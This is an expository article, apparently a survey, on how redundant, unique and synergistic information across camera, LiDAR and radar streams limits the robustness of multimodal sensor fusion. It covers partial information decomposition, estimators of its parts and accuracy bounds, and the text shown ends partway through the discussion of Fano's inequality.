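# Redundant and complementary sensor information as a limit on the robustness of multimodal fusion

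## Sensor fusion, corrupted streams and the meaning of robustness

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of the world. For example, a car may use a camera and a LiDAR to detect whether a pedestrian is in the road ahead. The camera records colour and texture, while the LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A program takes both inputs and outputs yes or no. Each input channel is a stream (many papers write "modality"), the quantity the program has to determine is the target, and the method for turning streams into an answer is the fusion rule. Sensor fusion is also used in medical imaging and in speech recognition from sound and lip movements, but most of the work on faulty streams concerns vehicles. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual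 division of labour: cameras for recognising things, LiDAR for precise depth, and radar for rain, fog and darkness, where cameras perform poorly.

Engineers classify fusion rules by the stage at which they combine the sensor streams. Early fusion joins raw measurements or low-level features, such as by adding depth as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Middle fusion runs each stream through its own network and merges the resulting features. Late fusion keeps the streams apart until close to the output, where it combines their separate predictions. Most recent camera-radar designs use middle fusion (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Late fusion still works with a single sensor, but such coarse merging often performs poorly (*DecoratingFusion*, 2025). A limit that comes from the contents of the streams applies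 to all three designs.

A second sensor can partly compensate for a fault in the first when both carry the same evidence, as Kim and Ghosh (2019) explain in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*. If glare blinds the camera, for example, the LiDAR still returns a person-shaped cluster of points. But this protection covers only the information the sensors share, and people mostly add a second sensor to measure something the first does not. A manufacturer who wanted only a backup would fit a second identical camera instead of a LiDAR. In Kim and Ghosh's illustration, both sensors capture whether an object is present, but only the camera captures colour and only the LiDAR captures depth. The LiDAR therefore cannot replace the camera when the task depends on colour, such as determining whether a traffic light is red.

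The overlap between what cameras and LiDAR detect on real roads varies with the object. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) labelled about 400,000 objects from three driving datasets according to which sensors had detected them. They found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks, and the difference did not depend on range. So about one cone in six had no LiDAR detection to fall back on. These percentages reflect the software as well as the sensors, because they count what particular detectors found. A cone that the LiDAR detector missed may still have left a few usable points in the cloud.

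### Three kinds of corruption

Whether a spare sensor helps depends on what has gone wrong. Papers use "robustness" for at least three situations, and a result about one may not hold for another.

In a known loss, a stream is missing or the system has discarded it, and a flag identifies that stream to the fusion rule. This happens, for example, when the LiDAR's cable comes loose and no data arrive. Coding theorists call this an erasure. It can occur without an attacker. An attacker can choose only which stream to cut, and knowledge of the system helps only with that choice. The usual assumption is that one stream is lost. When the camera or the LiDAR drops out, the detector in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) simply passes the remaining stream's features onward without fusing anything. Even after training with random sensor dropout, the detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept only 67.3% of its mean average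 precision (a standard detection score) without the LiDAR, compared with 85.2% without the camera.

Corruption is harder to handle when it is unidentified. The stream arrives on time and in the right format, but its values are arbitrary and no flag marks them as false. In the worst case, an attacker knows the fusion rule, every sensor's readings and the true answer, and can write anything into one stream. The designer may know that at most one stream is false, but not which one. Some ordinary faults come close to this. *SARFusion* (2026) lists missing cameras, dropped laser beams, bad weather, motion blur and misalignment between streams in space or time among the faults that degrade detectors. Misalignment can be harder to notice than a missing camera, because a LiDAR whose mounting has shifted by a few degrees still produces a plausible point cloud, with the points in the wrong place.

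A bounded perturbation is a change to a stream that has a limit on its size. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define it for a model f with k streams. The attacker picks one stream x_i and adds the change δ that does the most harm:

maximise L(f(x_i + δ, the other streams), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the model's loss, y the true answer and ε the size limit. In their experiments on video, ε for the images was 8/256 of the brightness range, small enough that much of the information in the picture should survive. Their attacker has full access to the model, including its defences, but can alter only one stream. They justify this restriction by arguing that separate sensors do not usually fail together, particularly when they are not physically coupled. That is reasonable for a scratched lens, but less so for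 a cause such as thick fog, which can degrade the camera and the LiDAR at once.

Zhou and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who has no access to the model's parameters or gradients and disturbs one sensor at a time. The camera attacks use blur or an extra lens, and one family of blurs imitates the effect sound waves can have on a camera's stabiliser. Moderate camera attacks still caused severe losses in object detection and depth estimation, whereas the radar attacks did less harm. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness". They attribute the difference to the networks' heavy reliance on dense camera features and to the filtering that fusion systems commonly apply to radar. The difference was measured only on five networks with these particular attacks, and a better-designed radar attack might narrow it.

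An attacker who can change a stream in any way could choose a small change, so unidentified corruption can always do at least as much damage as a bounded perturbation of the same stream. Known loss, however, can be either more or less damaging than a bounded perturbation. It removes everything in the stream, but the system knows that the stream is missing, while a perturbation removes less without the system being told.

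### Clean, average and worst-case accuracy

Clean accuracy, the share of right answers when every stream is intact, is of little use for predicting accuracy when a stream is corrupted. A linear model of Kim and Ghosh shows why. Suppose the target is y = z₁ + z₂ + 10z₃, with weights chosen for illustration, where the camera supplies z₁ and z₃ and the LiDAR supplies z₂ and z₃. Since both sensors carry z₃, a fusion rule can split the weight of 10 between the two copies in any proportion. If it puts 1 on the camera's copy and 9 on the LiDAR's, adding an error of 1 to both camera values shifts the answer by 1 + 1 = 2, while adding the same error to both LiDAR values shifts it by 1 + 9 = 10. If it splits the weight evenly, the shift is 1 + 5 = 6 in either case. Both rules make no errors on clean data, so there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce the balanced one.

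Average accuracy under random faults is the share of right answers when chance draws the fault from some stated distribution. Worst-case accuracy is the share of cases in which the rule stays right whatever the attacker does within the threat model:

worst-case accuracy = Pr[f(x′) = Y for every allowed corruption x′ of the streams x]

The two numbers, both between 0 and 1, can differ by as much as 1. Suppose the car's LiDAR scores +18 when a pedestrian is present and −18 when the road is empty, while the camera scores +5 or −5. The fusion rule adds the scores and answers "pedestrian" if the sum is positive. Clean accuracy is 100%. Now suppose the camera breaks, and its score in every frame is a random odd number from −19 to +19, with all twenty equally likely. The sum has the wrong sign only if the camera scores −19 when a pedestrian is present or +19 when the road is empty. The rule is therefore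 wrong in one frame out of twenty, so its average accuracy is 95% even though the camera produces pure noise.

An attacker with access to the same twenty values writes −19 whenever a pedestrian is there and +19 whenever the road is empty, which reduces worst-case accuracy to zero. He changes no more frames than the random fault did and uses only values that the fault could have produced, but he needs to know whether a pedestrian is present. If he could not tell and wrote −19 in every frame, he would hide every pedestrian but leave every empty road correctly classified, giving 50% accuracy when the two are equally common.

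Accuracy falls to zero here because the fusion rule uses addition. A rule that used only the LiDAR would keep 100% accuracy against this attacker, so the ceiling, meaning the highest accuracy that any fusion rule could reach under the stated corruption, is 100%. This defence works because the threat model lets the attacker corrupt only the camera, and it would fail if the attacker could choose either stream.

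Real networks can fail the same way as the adding rule. Yang and colleagues found that perturbing one stream could override two clean ones, and that a three-stream model did not necessarily do better than a one-stream model under the same attack. Some published measures combine an average with a worst case. Kim and Ghosh's training objective takes the maximum loss over streams but uses random noise within each, so it guards against the worst choice of sensor but only a typical disturbance of it. Yang and colleagues take the worst disturbance of a given stream and average the resulting loss over the data.

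### Entropy and mutual information

Accuracy measures how well a particular rule performs. Measuring how much evidence the streams hold requires information theory, and three of its quantities are enough to start with. The definitions below follow Scarlett (2025), *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at it, in bits:

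H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

If half of all frames contain a pedestrian, H(Y) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If only one frame in ten does, H(Y) falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is right 90% of the time.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which a stream removes. Write H(Y|X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains after reading X. Then

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

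In the earlier example, pedestrians appear in half the frames. Suppose the camera outputs one bit per frame to indicate whether a pedestrian is present. If that output is always correct, the camera supplies 1 bit of information. If the output is random and independent of whether a pedestrian is present, it supplies 0 bits. If it is wrong in a random 10% of frames, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the camera supplies 0.53 bits.

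Adding a stream never lowers the information available about the target. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, proves that observing two variables teaches at least as much about a third as observing one of them does. In practice, fusing a corrupted stream can still give worse results than using one sound sensor. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies this as a recurring failure and reports drops of 5 to 16 percentage points in a scene-labelling score under sensor failure and calibration drift. These findings are consistent with the inequality, which concerns an ideal reader who knows how the corruption behaves and can, at worst, disregard the stream. A network trained on clean data has not learned how the corruption behaves, so it keeps weighting a broken camera as if it worked. Later processing cannot repair the damage, because no computation on the streams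 can yield more information about the target than the streams contain. This is the data processing inequality, another standard result, given in Scarlett's notes.

Conditional mutual information is what one stream adds for a reader who already has another:

I(Y;X|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Let the camera C and the LiDAR L each output one bit that always matches the truth. The camera alone supplies 1 bit about the pedestrian, yet I(Y;C|L) = 0, because the LiDAR has already settled the matter. Replace the LiDAR's output with coin tosses and I(Y;C|L) becomes 1 bit. In between, let each sensor be wrong in 10% of frames, independently of the other. Either one alone supplies 0.53 bits, both together supply 0.74, and so the camera adds 0.21 bits to the LiDAR. The arithmetic rests on the chain rule:

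I(Y;C,L) = I(Y;L) + I(Y;C|L)

The last term is the camera's leave-one-out loss, which is the information about the target lost by removing the camera while keeping the LiDAR.

More information does not always make the fused answer more accurate, however. Two such sensors are both right in 81% of frames and both wrong in 1%. They disagree in the remaining 18%, where the fusion rule can do no better than guess, so it is right in another 9% of all frames. The total is 90%, the same as one sensor alone. The camera's 0.21 bits help identify the frames where the answer is uncertain, which is useful if the car can slow down and take another reading, but they do not make its yes-or-no answer right more often.

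The leave-one-out loss also does not distinguish between evidence that only the camera holds and evidence that emerges only from combining camera and LiDAR data. Removing the camera destroys both, and telling them apart requires definitions beyond the three quantities above.

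## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, from Williams and Beer's *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), splits the information that two streams hold about a target into four parts. Redundant information, R, is available from either stream alone. Unique information is available from only one stream, U₁ from the first and U₂ from the second. Synergistic information, S, is available only from both streams together. In Kim and Ghosh's example, an object's presence is redundant and its colour is unique to the camera. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with two letters, one encrypted and the other explaining how to decrypt it. The recipient learns nothing about the message from either letter alone.

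With X₁ for the camera, X₂ for the LiDAR and Y for the target, the parts add up as follows:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

Subtracting the last line from the first gives I(Y;X₁|X₂) = U₁ + S, which is the camera's leave-one-out loss.

### The quantity that the equations leave free

The mutual informations give three equations for four unknowns, so they do not determine the parts. Two small systems show the problem. In the first, the camera outputs a bit A and the LiDAR outputs a bit B, where A and B are independent fair coin flips, and the target is the pair (A,B). Each stream alone supplies 1 bit about the target, and the two together supply 2 bits.

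In the other system, an example from *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013), each stream has a second bit. The camera outputs A and W, and the LiDAR outputs B and W, where W is a third coin flip. The target is W together with the exclusive-or of A and B, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. Each sensor alone reveals W but nothing about the exclusive-or, so it supplies 1 bit about the target. Together they supply 2 bits.

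All three mutual informations are the same in both systems, but the streams share W in one system and nothing in the other. For either system, R = 0, U₁ = U₂ = 1, S = 0 satisfies the equations, as does R = 1, U₁ = U₂ = 0, S = 1, or any weighted average of the two.

What they do fix is the difference between redundancy and synergy:

R − S = I(X₁;Y) − I(X₁;Y|X₂)

This difference is called the co-information, and neuroscientists have long used it (often with the sign reversed) to tell synergy from redundancy. It is zero in both systems above. Williams and Beer point out that it can be zero when redundancy and synergy are present in equal amounts, and that a nonzero value shows only which is larger.

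The missing equation does not matter when a sensor is known to have failed. If the camera fails, the system keeps R + U₂ and loses U₁ + S, and both sums are ordinary mutual informations that need no further definition. The split among the four terms matters more when the streams have to be checked against each other. A disagreement about W would expose a fault, but A and B cannot be checked this way because every combination of their values is valid.

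### Two definitions of redundancy

Fixing any one of the four parts determines the other three. Williams and Beer fix R, using a measure they call I_min. They begin with the information a stream X supplies about one particular outcome y:

I(Y=y;X) = Σₓ p(x|y) [log₂(1/p(y)) − log₂(1/p(y|x))]

The bracket is the drop in surprise at y after reading x. For each outcome they take the stream that supplies less, and then average over outcomes:

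R = Σ p(y) · min{I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂)}

For the target (A,B), I_min gives a redundancy R of 1 bit, which is strange because A and B are independent and describe different halves of the target. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4 and therefore a surprise of 2 bits. Reading either A or B leaves two possible outcomes and a surprise of 1 bit. Each stream thus supplies 1 bit about every outcome, so the minimum is also 1 bit. Liardi and colleagues recount in their review that Harder and colleagues objected soon after the measure appeared that I_min compares only amounts of information, not whether the content is the same. The review also describes the complaint that describing the target in more detail can lower the redundancy.

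Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. If the camera has unique information, they argue, there must be some decision in which it is worth having. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains the idea through a person called Alice, who has to be able to prove that her variable contains information missing from the other one. Her proof would be a set of actions and rewards for which she earns more on average with her stream than someone else earns with the other. The average reward from a stream depends only on how that stream relates to the target. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require unique information to depend only on the two pairwise distributions, camera with target and LiDAR with target. Their definition is

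U₁ = min over Q of I_Q(Y;X₁|X₂)

where Q ranges over all joint distributions with the same two pairwise distributions as the real one. In other words, keep each sensor's own track record fixed and rearrange which camera readings occur alongside which LiDAR readings, until the camera adds as little as possible. Whatever it still adds is unique. Synergy is the real total, I(X₁,X₂;Y), minus the smallest total that any such rearrangement allows.

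When the target is (A,B), it determines both readings, so the real distribution is the only candidate. Therefore U₁ = I(Y;X₁|X₂) = 1 bit. The LiDAR also has 1 bit of unique information, and R and S are both zero.

The definitions can also differ when both find some redundancy. Suppose the road ahead contains nothing, a cone or a pedestrian, each with probability 1/3. The camera's bit is 1 only for the cone and the LiDAR's bit is 1 only for the pedestrian. Williams and Beer give an example with this structure, for which their definition gives R = 0.58 and U₁ = U₂ = S = 0.33. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues gives R = 0.25, U₁ = U₂ = 0.67 and S = 0. Under both definitions, losing the camera removes 0.67 bits of information.

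According to Liardi and colleagues, critics of the Bertschinger definition say that the rearrangement artificially inflates the correlation between the streams and so overstates redundancy. They also consider the decision problem behind it too restrictive, because in a more general game the unique information can depend on more than the pairwise distributions. However, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that their R is the smallest possible for any continuous decomposition that has no negative parts and obeys the pairwise requirement. A smaller R therefore requires giving up one of those conditions, and most critics attack the pairwise requirement. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to decomposition and find no consensus.

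### Three toy cases

The standard test cases use fair coin flips. The values below follow the Bertschinger definition, in bits.

| Target | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Leave-one-out loss, either stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied in both streams | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate bits, one in each stream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits, one in each stream | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

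Every definition that forbids negative parts gives the same decomposition for the copies, and likewise for the exclusive-or. With copies, each stream supplies 1 bit and so does the pair. Subtracting each stream's information from the pair's gives U₁ + S = 0 and U₂ + S = 0. Since no part can be negative, U₁, U₂ and S are all zero, and R = 1. With the exclusive-or, a camera reading of 0 leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the LiDAR. Each stream alone supplies nothing, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the whole bit is synergy. The definitions differ only on the separate bits, for which I_min gives R = 1 and S = 1.

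If one stream is lost, the best possible guess is still always right for the copies and right half the time in the other two cases.

### Correlated streams and noisy copies

Sensor streams can be correlated without being redundant, because redundancy counts only the information they share about the target. Suppose both sensors in the example with two separate bits also record the same 50/50 event unrelated to the target, such as whether the car has just hit a bump. The streams now share 1 bit of mutual information, but R is still zero and neither sensor is a better backup for the other than before.

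Streams can also be redundant without being correlated. Suppose an alarm should sound only when the camera sees a person and the LiDAR measures an object within ten metres, and that the two conditions are independent, each with probability one half. Each stream alone supplies 0.31 bits about the alarm, because the alarm is ruled out if either condition is false. In the Bertschinger decomposition, those 0.31 bits are redundant, another 0.5 bits are synergistic, and none are unique. Liardi and colleagues use the term "mechanistic redundancy" for redundancy that arises from how the target depends on the streams. A high correlation between camera and LiDAR features is therefore poor evidence that one could replace the other.

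Noise can keep two sensors from being purely redundant, even if an engineer would probably call them redundant because they measure the same thing. In the earlier example, each sensor is wrong in a random 10% of frames and provides 0.53 bits, and the leave-one-out loss is 0.21 bits. Purely redundant streams have a leave-one-out loss of zero, so the 0.21 bits must be unique information, synergistic information or a mixture of the two.

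Under the Bertschinger definition, the information gained by adding the second sensor is all synergy. Because the camera and the LiDAR have the same error rates, one of the rearrangements the definition permits makes them err in exactly the same frames. Neither sensor then adds anything to the other, so U₁ = U₂ = 0, R = 0.53 and S = 0.21.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) replaces the minimisation with explicit formulas. It also keeps the pairwise distributions, but computes U₁ from the joint distribution in which the streams are independent given the target. The two noisy sensors already meet this condition, so U₁ = U₂ = 0.21, S = 0 and R = 0.32.

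This answer has some appeal, because it seems odd to call the averaging-out of independent errors "synergy". But suppose the second stream duplicates the first, errors included, as if one camera fed two cables. The formula uses only the pairwise distributions, which have not changed, so it still assigns each cable 0.21 bits of unique information, and synergy has to be −0.21 bits for the terms to add up correctly. The Bertschinger definition handles the duplicate correctly, with R = 0.53 bits and the other terms zero. The leave-one-out loss is correct under both definitions, at 0.21 bits for independent errors and 0 for the duplicate.

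Engineers who call a camera and a LiDAR complementary usually mean that each measures something the other misses, which is unique information, but Bertschinger and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues use "complementary" as another name for synergy. From here on, the word covers both unique and synergistic information, because a known loss destroys both.

### Three or more streams

Adding a radar makes the decomposition much harder. Bertschinger and colleagues give 18 parts for three streams, and Williams and Beer give more than 5 × 10²² for eight.

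The number of parts grows so fast because redundancy and synergy can combine. Suppose the camera outputs a bit A, the LiDAR outputs a bit B, and the radar outputs their exclusive-or. A can then be recovered from the camera alone or from the LiDAR and radar together. The decomposition therefore needs a part for information that one stream shares with a pair of other streams.

This same system leads to a contradiction. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) takes all three bits as the target and assumes the identity axiom: when two streams together make up the target, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them. The proof is a matter of counting:

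1. The target holds 2 bits, because any two of its bits determine the third.
2. Any two streams are independent, so by the axiom they have no redundancy with each other.
3. The camera's bit is also available from the LiDAR and radar together. The part "camera, or LiDAR with radar" therefore holds 1 bit.
4. By symmetry, "LiDAR, or camera with radar" and "radar, or camera with LiDAR" hold 1 bit each.
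5. These three parts hold 3 bits out of a total of 2, so some other part must be −1 bit or lower.

A theorist can avoid this result by allowing negative parts or by dropping the identity axiom, though dropping the axiom again permits answers like the one I_min gives for two separate bits. The proof also treats the three-bit target as interchangeable with a two-bit one, and Liardi and colleagues mention that a theory in which outcome labels matter could reject that step.

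Lyu and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic, because no formula can recover the total information from its parts. They construct another system with three streams of three bits each, in which the target takes one bit from each stream. Each target bit is also recoverable from the other two streams. Under a short list of standard axioms, every part has the same value as in the exclusive-or system, but the total is 3 bits instead of 2. They therefore give up the full list of parts and measure only the information that each stream has and all the others lack, and the information that requires every stream at once.

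Co-information, an older measure, cannot reliably distinguish redundancy from synergy among three streams. Williams and Beer show that its extension to three streams equals +1 bit both for three copies of a bit and for the parity of three independent bits, where losing any one stream destroys all the evidence.

When only one stream is lost, it is simpler to treat the remaining streams as one, so that the two-stream equations apply again. The leave-one-out loss I(Y; X_i | the other streams) is well defined for any number of streams, but it does not measure how the evidence is spread among the remaining ones.

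### Estimating the parts from data

The toy cases have known probabilities, but a camera image has far too many possible values for a table of probabilities. Researchers therefore have to estimate the redundant, unique and synergistic parts from samples. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) gave an early algorithm for the Bertschinger minimisation. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presented two estimators that apply the same definition to large datasets.

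The CVX estimator sorts each stream's readings into a limited number of clusters and counts how often each combination of clusters and label occurs. It then considers all tables that preserve each stream's joint distribution with the label, and finds the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the label. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum, and CVX can handle about 100 clusters per stream.

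BATCH is for data that do not cluster well, such as video and audio. A neural network proposes a joint distribution for a small batch of examples. A normalising step then adjusts this distribution to be consistent with two classifiers, each trained on one stream. The network learns by gradient steps that increase the co-information.

The table below shows some of the results, with all values in bits. The last two columns are estimated leave-one-out losses, calculated by adding the published parts. Liang and colleagues used CVX for the first four datasets and BATCH for the rest.

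| Dataset and task | R | U₁ | U₂ | S | Lost without stream 1 | Lost without stream 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST, digits from image and sound | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| ENRICO, types of app screen | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| VQA 2.0, questions about pictures | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 5.79 | 4.92 |
| CLEVR, questions about pictures | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | 5.64 | 5.16 |
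| MOSEI, sentiment in speech | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MUSTARD, sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MIMIC, hospital records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The large synergies are unsurprising. A question about a picture usually cannot be answered without the picture, and sarcasm often consists of a clash between the words and the tone. AV-MNIST has hardly any redundancy. Nearly everything depends on the image (stream 1), so the sound would be a poor backup.

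None of these datasets pairs a camera with a LiDAR. The closest match to a vehicle's sensors is in a dataset of a simulated robot arm pushing a puck, where the inputs are a camera, a force sensor and the arm's position. BATCH attributed 1.79 bits to the image alone, the largest of the four parts.

Liang and colleagues also removed streams from trained models. The drop in performance correlated at 0.8 with the missing stream's unique information, measured on the model's own predictions. Some models lost accuracy even though the missing stream had almost no unique information. Among models where this unique information was 0.05 or less, the drop correlated at 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. This fits the equation for the leave-one-out loss, which includes U and S but not R.

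### How far to trust the estimates

Both estimators recover the exact parts when the target is the AND, OR or exclusive-or of two bits. They do much worse on harder synthetic data. Liang and colleagues generated this data as high-dimensional streams from hidden vectors, some private to one stream and some common to both. When the label depended only on the common vector, the reference value was 0.58 bits of redundancy, but BATCH estimated 0.29 and CVX estimated 0.16. When the label depended on a combination of the private vectors, the reference value was 0.56 bits of synergy. BATCH estimated 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy, and CVX estimated 0.14 of synergy and 0.07 of redundancy.

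The reference values also have problems. Liang and colleagues inferred the totals from the accuracy of the best trained model, using an inequality between accuracy and information, so errors in the totals may explain part of the shortfall. They also assumed that a label computed from two independent private vectors is purely synergistic. The alarm example shows that this assumption can fail, because independent inputs can have redundancy under the Bertschinger definition. Still, an estimator that mistakes synergy for redundancy will make a fusion system look more robust than it is.

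CVX also estimated 0.05 bits of synergy in the data that should have been purely redundant. Liang and colleagues attribute this to random noise in the labels. The clustering may also contribute, since two coarse summaries of one signal are noisy copies of it, and noisy copies have synergy under the Bertschinger definition.

Real datasets have no reference values for redundant, unique and synergistic information, so Liang and colleagues asked three annotators to rate each type in 50 examples from each of six datasets, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then rescaled the ratings to the same total as the estimates. The ratings and estimates agreed on the largest component in four of the six datasets. The annotators saw far more redundancy in AV-MNIST, 0.57 bits against an estimate of 0.10, perhaps because a person who can hear the digit hardly needs to see it. For sarcasm and humour, they hardly agreed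 on which information was unique and which was synergistic. The estimates are probably good enough to identify the largest component in a dataset, but too rough to support a claim about how many bits would remain after a fault.

Newer estimators try to avoid clustering. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) uses normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks, to work with Gaussian distributions in a latent space. An invertible change to one stream preserves its information about the target, whereas clustering can discard some of it. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives explicit formulas for Gaussian data with several streams.

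Liardi and colleagues report that several of the disputed definitions, including I_min and the Bertschinger definition, coincide for two Gaussian streams and a single Gaussian target variable. These definitions all set R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), which can give counterintuitive results. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities with equal variance, one measured by the camera and the other by the LiDAR. Each stream alone supplies 0.5 bits about the target, and all of it counts as redundant even though the sensors measure unrelated things.

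*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) keeps the same three equations but replaces each raw stream with a learned representation meant to preserve all of the stream's information about the target. If training fails to preserve all of it, the calculated parts describe the representation and may understate what the sensor recorded.

*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that no estimator can in general recover synergy from labelled examples of each stream alone plus unlabelled examples of the two together. Such data can only give upper and lower bounds. For example, suppose the target is the exclusive-or of two independent random bits, one from a camera and one from LiDAR. Any two of these three variables look like unrelated coin flips. A target that was unrelated to both sensors would produce the same data, so the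 synergy could be 1 bit or 0. Distinguishing the two cases requires labelled examples in which both sensors recorded the same scene.

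## The accuracy lost when a known stream is removed

When the LiDAR fails and the system knows it, the number of bits lost is the LiDAR's leave-one-out loss, whichever definition of redundancy is used:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y|X₁) = U₂ + S

Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization*, prove the version for any number of streams. If a system starts with a set N of streams and keeps only a subset M, then

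I(N;Y) − I(M;Y) = I(N∖M;Y|M) ≥ 0

where N∖M stands for the lost streams. When only stream i is missing, the middle term is the leave-one-out loss, I(Y; X_i | the other streams).

The loss from several simultaneous failures can differ from the sum of the leave-one-out losses. If three streams each carry a copy of the target bit, removing any one of them loses nothing, but removing all three loses 1 bit. When the target is instead the parity of three independent bits, one per stream, removing a single stream already loses the full 1 bit. The leave-one-out losses therefore sum to 0 bits in the first system and 3 bits in the second, although the three streams together provide 1 bit about the target in both.

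Cheng and colleagues give a condition that rules out the parity case. If the streams are independent once the target is known, removing a stream loses at least as much information about the target when fewer others remain. The two sensors that each err in a random 10% of frames meet this condition. The first failure loses 0.21 bits and the second loses 0.53. If the streams are slightly dependent given the target, the rule can fail, but by no more than the amount of that dependence in bits.

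### Reconstructing the missing stream

Many systems fill the gap by estimating the missing stream from the ones that still work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Missing Rates*, use the data processing inequality to prove that this adds no information about the target. If the estimate is X̂₂ = g(X₁), then

I(X₁,X̂₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y)

because anyone who has the camera's reading could compute the estimate from it. A generator that also uses random numbers does no better, since the random numbers have no connection with the scene. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy with two classes: the best possible classifier of processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the raw data.

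In the two-bit system, the camera outputs a bit A, the LiDAR outputs an independent bit B, and the target is the pair. If the LiDAR is lost, a network trained to reconstruct B with the least squared error will output the average of B given the surviving data. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) makes this point about missing streams in general. Here the average is 0.5, a value the LiDAR never produces. A generator that picks 0 or 1 at random gives realistic readings, but half of them are wrong. The best guess at the pair is right half the time with either method, but a fusion rule that treats the generated bit as a measurement will also assign full confidence to its wrong answers.

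Changing the training method does not help, because a trained network's weights are the same in every frame and hold no information about the particular frame in front of the car. The weights can hold knowledge of how the world usually looks. If the camera fails and the LiDAR measures an eight-sided sign, a network that has seen many stop signs can fill in the colour red. But I(X₁;Y) already counts this knowledge, since its definition assumes that the relationship between the stream and the target is known exactly. A stop sign's colour is redundant once its shape is known, but no amount of training will let a network infer a traffic light's current colour from the shape of its housing.

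Training therefore affects how close a real network comes to the limit, and the gap can be large. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a classifier that estimates the average of each class from examples and assigns a new reading to the nearer average. If each reading has 10,000 components, the class averages lie four standard deviations apart, and there are 100 training examples per class, their approximate formula gives an error rate of 29%. Projecting the readings onto 1,000 components that preserve the separation reduces the error rate to 9%, although the projection adds no information. The best possible classifier, which uses the true averages, has an error rate of 2.3% with or without the projection.

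Reconstruction can help a real network in the same way. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Dynamic Modality Selection for Incomplete Multimodal Classification*, found that some reconstructed streams were blurry and others belonged to the wrong class. Their system adds a reconstruction only when it appears to make the prediction more reliable, judged by how closely the combined features resemble training examples of the predicted class. This improved accuracy by 1.61% to 3.88% on three datasets. The gain must have come from better use of the surviving streams, because they were the only evidence about each case. Liu and colleagues also find reconstruction useful as a training exercise. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation* trains a network on incomplete data to reproduce the internal features of a teacher network that receives every stream, rather than the raw stream itself.

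Li, Du and colleagues (2023) write in *What Makes for Robust Multi-Modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?* that when a task needs both streams, new training algorithms "might not" mitigate the decline. The claim can be stronger for information that only the missing stream carried, because no training algorithm can recover it.

The argument depends on counting every source of evidence. The last good camera frame before a failure still carries information about the present, and so does a stored map combined with the car's position. Each counts as another surviving stream and belongs to the right of the bar in I(Y; X_i | the other streams).

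It also assumes that the failure has nothing to do with the scene. If oncoming headlights make the camera cut out, the blackout is evidence that a car is approaching, so a system that detects the blackout has more evidence than the LiDAR alone provides. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) proves that if the pattern of gaps depends on the target only through the complete readings, the incomplete data and that pattern together can never carry more information about the target than the complete data. They can carry more when that condition fails. For example, a hospital may scan only the patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a fracture, and that suspicion may draw on things that no stream records.

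### From bits to accuracy

Fano's inequality turns the uncertainty that remains into a limit on accuracy. For a target with K possible answers and a guess that is wrong with probability P,

H(Y|X₁) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1)

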